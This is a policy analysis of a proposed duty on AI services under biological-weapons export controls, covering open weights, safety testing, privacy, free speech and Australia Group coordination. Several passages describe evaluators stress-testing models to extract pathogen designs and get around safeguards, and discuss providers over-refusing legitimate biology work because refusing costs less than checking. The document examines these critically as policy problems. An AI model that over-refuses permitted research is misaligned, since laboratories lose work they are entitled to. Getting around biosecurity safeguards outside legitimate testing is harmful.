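A government could instead put AI models with certain dangerous capabilities on a control list. For example, the developer of a model that could reliably design more transmissible viruses might need a licence to send the weights abroad. The developer would know its obligations in advance, and nobody would have to guess what a customer intended.

Rivera considers a model's capability a better guide to risk than the computation used to train it, because a specialised model may become highly capable with little computation. But he stresses that capability thresholds require robust evaluation methods, and he wants the American government to work with outside experts to define which abilities matter. Until they do, two laboratories could test the same tool and disagree about whether it belongs on the list.

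Carter and Butchello offer a rougher way to sort tools. They would consider a higher risk level for a model if its developer used new experimental data, if it can produce designs very different from anything in nature, or if it works across a wide range of organisms. Their high-risk example is a model trained on dangerous pathogen genomes and checked by its developer against new laboratory results. These factors are easier to establish than a model's full abilities, but they are indirect, and a harmless model could meet one of them.

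The American experience with listing AI models is discouraging. BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's list entry for certain model weights, and removed the entry in November 2026. But the objections to the wider rule concerned its effects on industry and American allies, so its failure doesn't prove that a narrow biological entry would fail.

For exports of model weights, a good capability list would work better than a catch-all. Once a foreign laboratory has a copy of a very dangerous model, the developer may never find out how it is used, so reviewing the transfer beforehand is safer. A catch-all could then cover tools just below the list's threshold, as it does for a 15-litre fermenter. A list is less suitable for everyday queries to a hosted model, because it would put the same burden on a vaccine laboratory as on a weapons programme.

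### When anyone can download the weights

A catch-all duty cannot control the use of a model once anyone can download its weights. The user runs a private copy, so there is no provider to notice a suspicious request, receive a government warning or suspend the service. Rivera reaches the same conclusion about monitoring, because anyone can copy an open model, change it and run it privately. Carter and Butchello add that the developer can probably never withdraw the model, since others can keep sharing it.

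Withholding the weights may not be enough either. If a developer publishes the code and the training data, a skilled user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. The cost of training may deter most people, but it will deter fewer if computing becomes cheaper.

A firm that hosts an open model as a paid service has the same duty under the draft as the host of a closed one, but a customer who loses access can download the model and keep using it. The draft would not cover a cloud company that only rents out computers, because it doesn't provide the model. Such a company may also be unable to see what its customer is running.

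A government could try to extend the duty to publication by requiring developers to seek permission before releasing weights. That rule would work differently from a catch-all, which depends on information about a particular customer. A developer who publishes a model has no particular customer to consider, so officials would have to judge the model's capabilities instead, as they do when drawing up a control list.

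The duty would keep some value even where a good open model exists. Carter and Butchello point out that running a model takes computing power and technical skill, so many people will prefer a hosted version with a simple interface. The duty could affect those users, who are probably the less skilled ones, but it would do little about a well-funded state programme with its own computers and programmers.

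After someone downloads the model, the next chance to intervene is when they try to turn a design into physical material. Rivera calls this one of the last checkpoints before someone could build something harmful, and recommends that DNA synthesis firms update their screening for AI-generated sequences. Unlike the developer of an open model, a synthesis firm can still question a customer and refuse an order.

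## What would the duty cost research, safety testing and access?

Most of the burden of a catch-all duty would fall on people with no interest in weapons. Safety testers ask AI models for dangerous information, so their work looks like the misuse they are trying to prevent. A small laboratory may pay a provider less in a year than the provider would spend on a single enquiry into the laboratory's work. Better drafting could reduce these burdens, but American free-speech law would probably require a larger role for courts than the draft clause gives them.

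### When a safety test is also an export

Before releasing a model, the large American developers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. In their December 2025 article on export controls, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that American export law hinders these tests. Evaluators may ask the model to design a pathogen sequence and write a matching laboratory protocol, or discuss ideas for a weapon with it at length. They record what it reveals and how easily they get around its safeguards. Both these records and the evaluators' questions can contain controlled technology.

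Many of the best evaluators are foreign, so showing them a controlled answer can be a deemed export even inside the United States. Getting permission can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish their tests in weeks. A developer must then delay the release, leave foreign experts out or risk breaking the law. Leaving them out could weaken the testing because the field is small. Bloomfield and colleagues point to a paper in *Science*, by researchers working in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, that exposed weaknesses in DNA synthesis screening and helped to fix them.

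The problem is less serious under the EAR than under ITAR, the State Department's rules on military exports. The EAR often require no licence for evaluators from Australia Group countries, such as Britain. ITAR covers biological agents designed or modified for military use, and it requires permission for almost any transfer of related technical data to a foreigner. Its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover biological agents. Permissions under either set of rules can last several years, so a developer with a stable team might have to wait only once. The rules are probably most harmful when a test needs a new specialist at short notice.

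OpenAI made a similar complaint in October 2025. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, asked the White House's science office to have BIS and the State Department either issue general authorisations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks or confirm that companies don't need them. Companies could then work with vetted staff without a long licensing process. The request suggests that at least one large developer considers the obstacle real, though Lehane also asks for relief from state AI safety laws in the same document. Neither Lehane nor Bloomfield and colleagues report how many tests companies have delayed, narrowed or abandoned.

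A broad government order can disrupt testing much more. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic cut off the company's own foreign employees. A second letter exempted them two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

### Does testing count as support for weapons work?

Bloomfield and colleagues raise a second doubt, which affects American testers too, about the words "may assist or benefit" in the US-person control. If an American on a safety team gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon, she might worry that she has assisted in designing one. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that she hasn't, because testing a model is fundamentally different from developing a weapon, but BIS has not confirmed this, and the penalties include prison.

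Their reading is convincing, since there is no weapons project for an ordinary safety test to assist. But "may" is a broad word, and a cautious company lawyer could point out that a report on how to get around a model's safeguards would be useful to someone trying to build a weapon. BIS could resolve most of this doubt with a page of guidance.

The draft clause in the previous section would create a similar problem for outside testers. A security researcher in Toronto might open an ordinary account and try to get pathogen instructions out of a chatbot. An employee who read the conversation would have reasonable grounds for suspicion, so the provider would have to withhold the service and ask questions. If the researcher works under contract to the provider, she can resolve this with one email. If she is independently checking the provider's safety claims, she may have little to show except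 a personal website, and the provider would decide whether to believe her even though her findings might embarrass it.

### A safe harbour for testers

Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to issue guidance first. It would confirm that good-faith biosecurity testing needs no licence under the US-person control, explain which licences suit longer projects, and guarantee response times for testing-related applications. The agencies would then create a safe harbour, an exception that would let approved organisations test models with foreign specialists without seeking permission each time. Those organisations might have to screen staff, keep records for the government to inspect and undergo periodic audits, and the exception might cover only specialists from low-risk countries.

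That last condition would make the exception easier to defend, but it could exclude a good virologist because of her nationality. Approval by organisation may also favour large developers over independent researchers. The draft clause could include its own exception, stating that good-faith testing is not work towards a weapon and requiring the authority to keep a register of testers that individuals can join. A provider could check the register before suspending anyone. Registration should not excuse everything, because a tester who starts ordering pathogen DNA is no longer just testing a model.

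Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep some export liability. A developer that may be liable for its public model's answers has a reason to check what the model will reveal before releasing it. A safe harbour should therefore protect testing but not careless release. A catch-all duty would give developers less reason to test, because it depends on what a company knows about a customer, and a safety test shows only what the model can do.

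Neither agency appears to have adopted the safe harbour. In October 2026 the State Department finished a 90-day effort to revise ITAR. According to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*, it plans a general licence for shipments of specified defence articles to highly trusted foreign governments, and aims to decide licence applications in 50 days where practicable, down from 60. A licence for governments would not obviously help a foreign biologist at an AI company, and 50 days is still too long for a test that takes a few weeks. One of the department's proposals would clarify the line between controlled technical data and general descriptions, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Rule on Broad Revisions to ITAR and its U.S. Munitions List*. This might make it easier to share a summary of test results, but probably not the results themselves.

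The Bureau of Industry and Security's main new rule of the autumn, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with chips and data centres. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 may be more useful to testers. It directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, republished in part by Homeland Security News Wire, argues for building this into a public, risk-based system for foreign staff. Vetting could give officials a reason to grant a licence quickly, though it would not replace one.

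### When refusing is cheaper than asking

A provider can obey a catch-all duty by investigating doubtful customers or by refusing to serve them. Suppose a small laboratory pays $30 a month for a protein-design tool, and a biologist at the provider spends four hours, at $100 an hour, resolving a question about its work. The enquiry costs $400, which is more than the $360 the laboratory pays in a year. A provider that expects several such enquiries about similar laboratories would make more money by turning them all away.

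American sanctions on Iran exempt medicine, but many banks have declined to handle payments for it because the fees are small and the penalties for a mistake can be enormous. AI companies would face the same imbalance, since serving a weapons laboratory could ruin a provider, while refusing a vaccine laboratory would probably not lead to prosecution.

Companies already refuse many legitimate biology requests, even without a catch-all duty. Anthropic's decision to narrow Fable 5's biology restrictions suggests that providers have some commercial reason to correct excessive caution, at least when it affects many customers. A laboratory in Accra with one subscription has much less influence. Rivera notes in a 2025 white paper for EBRC, an engineering-biology consortium, that design tools could advance vaccines, farming and precision medicine, so some projects that lose access could be very important.

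Delay would make the problem worse. BIS has been processing licence applications more slowly on average since early 2025, after heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The draft's deadlines would be ambitious even for a well-staffed agency. If officials missed a deadline in a case of suspicion, a nervous provider might still keep the service suspended, because the draft does not require the provider to resume it.

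A government could limit how often providers have to judge a customer's purpose. Pannu (2025) asked Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, define the narrow subset of biological models that pose risks to society. The suspicion trigger could apply only to those models, while the informed and awareness triggers covered every service. The provider of a tool for designing detergent enzymes would then need to make few enquiries. However, this approach would introduce some of the delay that comes with any control list.

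The law could also protect a provider that asked sensible questions, recorded the answers and made an honest mistake. Without that protection, a provider with doubts about a customer is always safest refusing. Officials could ask large providers to publish how many biology customers they turned away and from which countries, which would at least show whether the duty was leading to such refusals.

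### Losing whole countries

Country bans are the easiest precaution for a provider to apply, since they don't require reading any messages, but a customer's country is a poor guide to whether she wants a weapon. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, Simon (2026) argues that excluding people by nationality reduces American research capacity and drives talent elsewhere. He recommends openness as the default for fundamental research, with safeguards for clearly defined sensitive areas. The brief mostly concerns relations with China, but his reasoning also supports judging a biology customer by her project instead of her country.

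Customers who lose access can go elsewhere. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* treats the suspension of Anthropic's two models as a warning to foreign businesses that Washington can cut them off without notice. It reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models, many of them downloadable, handled about 61 per cent of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. That figure covers all uses and only one platform, so it does not show what biologists would do. But the duty would not cover a laboratory that switched to a downloaded model, so excessive caution could make the duty less effective as well as less fair.

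American law partly addresses competition from abroad. Just Security explains that BIS can relax a control when foreign suppliers offer a comparable item, although it assesses items one at a time. If anyone can get an ordinary biology model from another country, there is good reason not to restrict it. But foreign availability is a weak reason to keep serving a laboratory that officials believe is building a weapon, since the alternative may be less convenient or less capable.

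### The dispute over Article X

Many governments would see restrictions on foreign biologists as part of an older dispute over access to technology. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Under Article X, its members also promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses of biology. They must carry out the convention without hampering each other's economic and technological development. Access to a hosted design tool may fall within that promise, although the convention predates such tools.

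Iran, Cuba and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, have long complained that the Australia Group obstructs Article X. Most of the Group's participants are wealthy and none is in Africa. They agree among themselves which exports need a licence, then apply those rules to buyers in countries that had no say. The critics would prefer that all the convention's members negotiate the rules, and some have asked for a way to challenge licence refusals.

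The Group's answer relies on Article III, which forbids members to transfer biological weapons to anyone or help anyone make them. A government can hardly keep that promise without checking some exports. The Group's guidelines also state that participants do not intend to impede trade or cooperation that could not contribute to weapons. Its supporters can add that participants refuse very few licences, and that India, once a critic of such supplier groups, joined in 2018.

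However, refusal rates leave out buyers who never apply. Since the same countries have accepted both articles, the disagreement is mainly about who decides whether a purpose is peaceful. Under the Australia Group's system, the supplier's government decides alone.

One advantage of a catch-all over a list is that a laboratory like the Colombian one can start work without asking a foreign government. But a catch-all refusal can be harder to challenge, because a laboratory that loses a service may never learn what officials suspect, whereas a buyer of listed equipment can at least look up the item's specifications.

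The draft's right of appeal would help only if the independent body could examine secret intelligence. In some immigration and terrorism cases, Britain uses security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to argue for people who cannot see the evidence against them. A similar arrangement would be slow and expensive, but it would give a foreign laboratory more protection than most export-control systems do.

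Governments that adopted the duty could also make access easier for little-known or poorly funded laboratories, for example by paying an independent body to verify them once so that each provider did not have to repeat the work. Fewer peaceful projects would then lose access because checking them costs too much, though this would not satisfy countries that object to the Australia Group in principle.

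### Reading messages and reporting customers

Scientists tell AI models things they would not put in an order for a fermenter. A conversation may contain an unpublished result, a patient's medical history or complaints about a rival. Under the draft, a provider's employee might read that conversation, and officials might then receive part of it.

American law on child sexual abuse images is a useful precedent. It requires online companies to report such images when they know about them, but not to search their customers' files. This limit also helps under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not searches that a private company chooses to make. If the government compelled providers to scan every biology conversation, a court might treat the companies as government agents and exclude the evidence. The draft is easier to defend in court because it has no monitoring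 duty.

Mistaken reports can do lasting harm. In 2021 Google's systems flagged photographs that a San Francisco father had taken of his young son for a doctor. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore his account. Biological work is harder to judge than most photographs, so a duty to report suspicion would probably produce similar mistakes. A scientist who lost her account might lose her notes and several months of work.

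The draft should therefore let officials use a report only to investigate biological weapons. It should require them to delete the report when they clear the customer, and to tell her about it afterwards unless that would expose a source. A provider should send only the relevant messages, not the customer's whole history. These rules matter most for the suspicion trigger, because many of the people it affects will be innocent.

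Providers may also need to compare information about customers who spread suspicious work across several services. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University proposes a database for the same problem in DNA synthesis, where a customer can split one dangerous order among several firms. An accredited third party would run it, and firms could not see orders placed with their competitors. A version for AI services could compare project descriptions or protein sequences without giving every provider a copy. It would still create a central store of valuable research, so a breach could be much worse than one at a single company.

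### Can a government license answers to questions?

The First Amendment may protect an AI company's answers as speech, and it may also protect a customer's right to receive them, but courts have not settled how much protection model outputs get. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, think outputs may get some. They conclude that the Constitution significantly constrains AI governance, and they examine model licensing as one of the proposals at risk.

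The same problem arose with export controls on encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged rules that required a licence before he could publish the source code of an encryption program online. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. The draft differs from those rules because it restricts a particular customer's use of a service based on what she may do with it, whereas Bernstein wanted to publish his work to everyone.

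The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* is more favourable to the duty. The Court upheld a ban on knowingly giving foreign terrorist groups expert advice, even when the advice was only speech about peaceful activities. A provider that knowingly helps a foreign weapons laboratory has a much weaker free-speech claim than the advisers in that case. But the Court did not suggest that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic organisations, and the draft also covers domestic customers.

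The suspicion trigger is the hardest part to defend because it stops lawful questions before anyone has established a weapons purpose. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, shows what safeguards a court might demand. The Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, prove their case and obtain a prompt ruling from a judge to keep a film off the screen. The draft has short deadlines, but it leaves the customer to appeal, and the appeal goes to an "independent body" that might not be a court. A licence decision could take 30 days, and a provider that reports actual awareness must keep the service suspended until officials answer, however long that takes.

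The government could argue that *Freedman* does not apply because the duty restricts weapons work, not ideas. That argument is strongest when a customer has said she wants to make a weapon, and weakest when a reviewer has merely found her questions odd. For customers in the United States, a legally safer version of the duty would let a provider pause the suspicious work for a few days while it asked questions. Officials would have to persuade a judge to allow a longer suspension.

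## Could such a duty spread through the Australia Group and beyond?

A duty on AI services could spread as the catch-all for goods did, but probably slowly. The goods rule took about a decade to get from American law into the Australia Group's guidelines, and by 2016 fewer than a third of the world's countries had a catch-all. The Group has discussed AI at its last three annual meetings without announcing any measure to control it. Its system for coordinating refusals also excludes catch-all cases, which matters more for AI services than for goods because a refused customer can open an account abroad the same day.

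### How the rule for goods travelled

The United States had a catch-all by 1991 and the EU by 1994, so when the Australia Group's participants agreed on theirs in 2002, many were committing to a rule they already had. A duty on AI services would probably start the same way, with a few governments passing laws and the Group adopting what worked. A participant doesn't have to wait for the others, because under paragraph 8 of the Group's guidelines each government can apply the guidelines to unlisted items, and can restrict exports for other reasons of public policy if it respects its treaty obligations.

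The EU could speed up adoption of such a duty. It is the only regional organisation with a common legal framework for dual-use controls, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. All 27 EU countries participate in the Group, so one amendment to the EU regulation would change the law in nearly two-thirds of the Group's 42 countries.

Countries outside the Group can declare that they will follow its guidelines and control lists, which the Group calls adherence. The Australia Group (2024) says adherents receive information and advice from the chair and participants. Albania and Montenegro adhered in 2025, the first to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. Many other countries use the Group's lists in their own laws without adhering. A list is easier to copy than a catch-all. A government can translate and enact a list, but a catch-all's informed trigger works only if officials know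 which buyers to worry about.

The Group also tries to persuade outsiders directly. In 2024 it singled out transport hubs as countries that should adopt its rules, and Singapore joined an outreach session at the next plenary (Australia Group, 2025). At the 2026 meeting, Japan described its own work with the Philippines and other Asian countries (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, 2026). Transport hubs matter for goods because buyers can route shipments through them. For AI services, the Group would instead have to concentrate on countries with AI companies and data centres, though Singapore would be a priority for both.

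### Catch-all laws outside the Group

In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. States must control weapons-related materials and make it a crime to possess them, as the Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains. A Council committee monitors what states do. Its mandate runs until November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022).

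UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires export controls but not a catch-all. It defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that appear on national control lists or that treaties and arrangements already cover. Neither an unlisted fermenter nor access to a hosted AI model fits that definition. The resolution mentions services connected with exports, but its examples are financing and transport.

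The best count of catch-all laws comes from the UN Security Council 1540 Committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016). It recorded some form of catch-all control in 60 of 193 countries, mainly members of export control groups. If all 41 countries then in the Australia Group were among the 60, only 19 countries outside the group had a catch-all control.

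| Measure | Countries in 2011 | Countries in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Border controls on biological materials | 167 | 176 |
| Ban on assisting biological weapons work | 115 | 146 |
| Export control law for biological materials | 113 | 103 |
| Export licensing for biological materials | 87 | 83 |
| Controls on end users | 71 | 77 |
| Some catch-all control | 59 | 60 |

Catch-alls hardly spread in those five years, while bans on assisting biological weapons work spread quickly. The two declines in the table may not mean that countries repealed their laws, since the Committee attributed a similar fall in rules on securing biological materials to a stricter reading of national legislation.

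The bans on assistance are useful for AI because they can apply without an export. By 2016 a company that knowingly helped a terrorist group design a pathogen could have faced prosecution in about three-quarters of the world's countries. But these bans are little help when a customer's purpose is merely doubtful.

All these figures count laws, whether or not governments enforce them. The Committee also records enforcement measures, but many of these are penalties written into legislation, and its report has no separate figure for the enforcement of catch-alls. A government can have catch-all powers and rarely use them, as the EU's licensing figures suggest.

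Coverage also varies by region. The Committee found that countries in its Western European group had 90 per cent of the border and export measures it looked for, compared with 36 per cent in Asia and the Pacific and 18 per cent in Africa. It pointed out that such figures do not reflect differences in what countries produce. A missing law matters less in a country with no AI companies, but that could change if a reseller set up there.

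UN sanctions on North Korea include a catch-all rule that requires every member state to block any item it determines could contribute to North Korea's weapons programmes, according to Rietbroek, who writes for a sanctions trade association. The Security Council could in theory adopt a similar rule for AI services, but any of its five permanent members could veto it. The North Korea rule is still binding, but the Council lost its main source of information about compliance in 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

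### What Chinese and Indian law cover

China does not belong to the Australia Group, but its catch-all is broader on paper than the Group's. Article 12 of China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers unlisted goods, technologies and services. A company needs a licence if officials tell it that an export may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or if it knows or "should know" this. The "should know" standard can cover a careless exporter that was unaware of the danger.

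This article names services, which the Group's guidelines do not, so a Chinese company that hosted a biological model for a foreign laboratory could plausibly need a licence. But foreign governments have little way of checking how often Chinese officials apply the article to biology. It also covers risks to China's "national security and interests", so officials could use it in a trade dispute unrelated to weapons.

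India had a catch-all long before it joined the Group in 2018. Its Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2005 forbids anyone to export material, equipment or technology knowing that the recipient intends to use it to make biological weapons. This ban does not mention services, although India's main foreign trade law has extended controls to some services since 2010. Membership added a say in the Group's decisions and access to what other participants share.

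### What the Group has said about AI

The Australia Group has no public position on AI beyond acknowledging that it has benefits and risks. The chair's 2024 statement listed AI among the technologies participants had discussed, along with DNA synthesis, synthetic chemistry and automation. The wording about benefits and risks first appeared in the 2025 statement and was repeated almost exactly in 2026. None of the three statements mentions biological design tools or hosted models.

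The Strategist urged the Group in August 2025, between the second and third of those meetings, to prioritize its work on AI. Participants may have done so in private, since they publish only a summary of their discussions. But they could not keep a new control secret for long, because companies would need to know about it. The Group announced updates to its control lists in all three years, and in 2024 it also revised the factors it considers when adding an item, but it announced nothing similar for AI.

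Under those factors, the Group would have to stretch its present categories. The Australia Group defines the "items" it may list as chemicals, biological agents, certain facilities and equipment, and related technology and software. Read literally, the factors require biological software to relate to dual-use biological equipment. Software that runs a fermenter clearly does, but a model that designs proteins may not relate to any particular machine. To list even a downloadable design tool, the Group might therefore have to change the factors, which it describes as flexible, or read them generously.

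### What participants would have to agree

The simplest approach would be to decide that "intangible transfers" include answers from a hosted model. The guidelines already cover intangible transfers of technology and software, such as an emailed manual, and participants discussed how to control them at all three plenaries. But participants would need to interpret the term the same way. Suppose a foreign laboratory asks a hosted model for help purifying a protein. One government might treat the answer as a transfer of technology. Another might decide that the provider had performed a service and transferred nothing, and a third might consider the answer too general to control. All three could claim to follow paragraph 7, although only the first would apply it to the provider.

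Adding services to the guidelines by name would be clearer. The Group has done something similar for brokers, who arrange sales between other parties. Under its guidelines, participants should have measures that let them act against illicit brokering services connected with listed items. This precedent is helpful but limited, because it does not cover unlisted items, applies only to participants, and commits them only to "make every effort" within their own legal systems.

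Because the Group works by consensus, a single government could block even a modest change. Governments would probably find it easiest to agree on the informed trigger, since each would decide for itself when to send a warning. The suspicion trigger would be much harder, because participants already disagree about using it for goods. A government might also object that its constitution protects AI answers as speech, or fear that its AI companies would lose customers to competitors in countries outside the Group.

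Participants would need national authority over services. Australia's 1995 Act already provides most of this authority, and the United States could use its control on US persons to cover services for foreign customers. EU countries would each have to extend their rule on technical assistance to cover unlisted items, or amend the EU regulation together.

The Group deals with exports, so it is also the wrong forum for the part of the draft duty that covers domestic customers. Resolution 1540 is a better basis for that part because it requires states to prohibit assistance to non-state weapons makers, whether or not anything crosses a border. But the resolution offers little help when the customer is a government laboratory, and state programmes are a large part of the Group's work. In 2026 the Group's participants discussed concerns about Russia, Iran and North Korea.

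### A customer refused in one country

Suppose Britain and Canada both adopt the draft duty. A foreign research institute uses a British company's protein-design tool, and British intelligence begins to suspect the institute is working on a weapon. Officials warn the company, which suspends the service, and they later refuse a licence. The institute's scientists save their results, find a Canadian company with a similar tool and open an account that afternoon. The Canadian company sees a new customer with a plausible project and has no reason to be suspicious. Canadian officials have no reason either, because Britain has not told them anything.

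The Group's no-undercut rule, a promise to consult, does not help here because it excludes catch-all refusals, and members share news of them only voluntarily. The guidelines do not explain why, but governments may have wanted to protect the intelligence behind these refusals, or may have been unwilling to let another country's suspicions delay their trade in ordinary goods.

A buyer of unlisted equipment can exploit the same gap, but more slowly. If Britain blocks an institute's fermenter order, the institute has to find another manufacturer, agree a price and wait for delivery. That gives Britain several weeks to warn Canada, and Canadian customs officers can still stop the crate at the port. But an online service may give the institute a useful answer within minutes. If Britain's warning arrives the following week, Canada can close the account, but the institute will already have the answer.

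Removing the exclusion would not be enough. The no-undercut rule requires a government to consult only when it is considering a licence, and in this example nobody has asked Canada for one. Canada needs the information earlier, so it can warn its companies before the institute contacts them.

The rule covers only a sale "essentially identical" to the refused one, and that test would not work well for AI services either. For equipment, it means the same or similar specifications and the same consignee. But two AI models with very different specifications may help equally well with a protein, and a customer can change the name on an account much more easily than the address of a laboratory. A version for services would have to compare the people and the project instead.

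Participants could agree to share the essential details of a warning, including names, email domains and billing addresses, within a day. Each government would then decide whether to warn its own providers. Sharing warnings would also spread mistakes. If Britain had confused the institute with another of the same name, an innocent laboratory could lose access in dozens of countries, so governments would have to circulate corrections just as quickly.

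Past practice gives some reason to doubt that voluntary sharing would be enough. GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, found that the United States reported none of its 27 export refusals to the Group between 1996 and 2001, although the Group's procedures called for reporting them. That evidence is old, and participants agreed in 2024 that the Group's processes for handling refusals were important. Governments might still hesitate to share secret suspicions with 41 others. A few countries with large AI industries could start by sharing warnings among themselves.

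### Is a club of major suppliers enough?

Supporters of starting with a small group can point to the Australia Group, which began with 15 countries without waiting for every chemical supplier to join. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all headquartered in countries that now participate, so a few governments could cover many of the most capable hosted models. Waiting for worldwide agreement would leave those models without a common rule for years.

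The opposing view is that AI is too easy to replace. A customer turned away by an American company can try a Chinese service, or download an open model and use it without a provider. Switching chatbots takes no special skill, so this problem is not limited to well-equipped state programmes.

Refusing a weapons maker access to the best hosted models withholds something valuable if those models can solve laboratory problems that foreign and open ones can't, but it mostly causes inconvenience if the difference is small. The difference may also vary by task, since a freely available model could be excellent at predicting protein structures and poor at explaining why an experiment failed.

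Even if only some countries adopted the duty, their officials could learn who was seeking help. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company was left with 12 dangerous customers whose explanations it could not verify. If nine of them moved to an equally good foreign service, the duty would deny help to only three. But the draft would require the company to report all 12, and officials could then watch for their orders of DNA or equipment. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger against a duty that only cuts off access than against one that also requires reports.

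It is also a good argument for keeping the duty narrow. Each time a harmless laboratory moves abroad to avoid intrusive questions, the club loses a customer and using services outside the club becomes more normal for biologists. A weapons scientist who makes the same move then attracts less attention.

Bringing China in would help much more than adding small countries, but China need not join the Group. It could announce that Article 12 covers hosted biological models and agree to receive warnings about particular customers. Two documents show some unofficial support for cooperation, though neither commits a government to anything. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), published in February 2026 by the American non-profit NTI and the Chinese arms control association CACDA, called for cooperative measures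 to stop non-state actors from misusing biology. Recommendations informed by a separate expert dialogue, organised by INHR and CNAS (2025), warned of profound risks from AI-driven biological design.

The joint statement's emphasis on non-state actors is probably realistic. China and the United States would both have reason to stop a terrorist group from making a pathogen, and could share a suspect's name without revealing much. They would find it far harder to cooperate over a state laboratory in a country friendly to one of them. American officials would not want to disclose how they knew about it, and Chinese officials might see the warning as an attempt to hurt a partner or a Chinese company. A club of suppliers could therefore work with China against terrorists but still have no reliable way to stop a state programme from using Chinese services.
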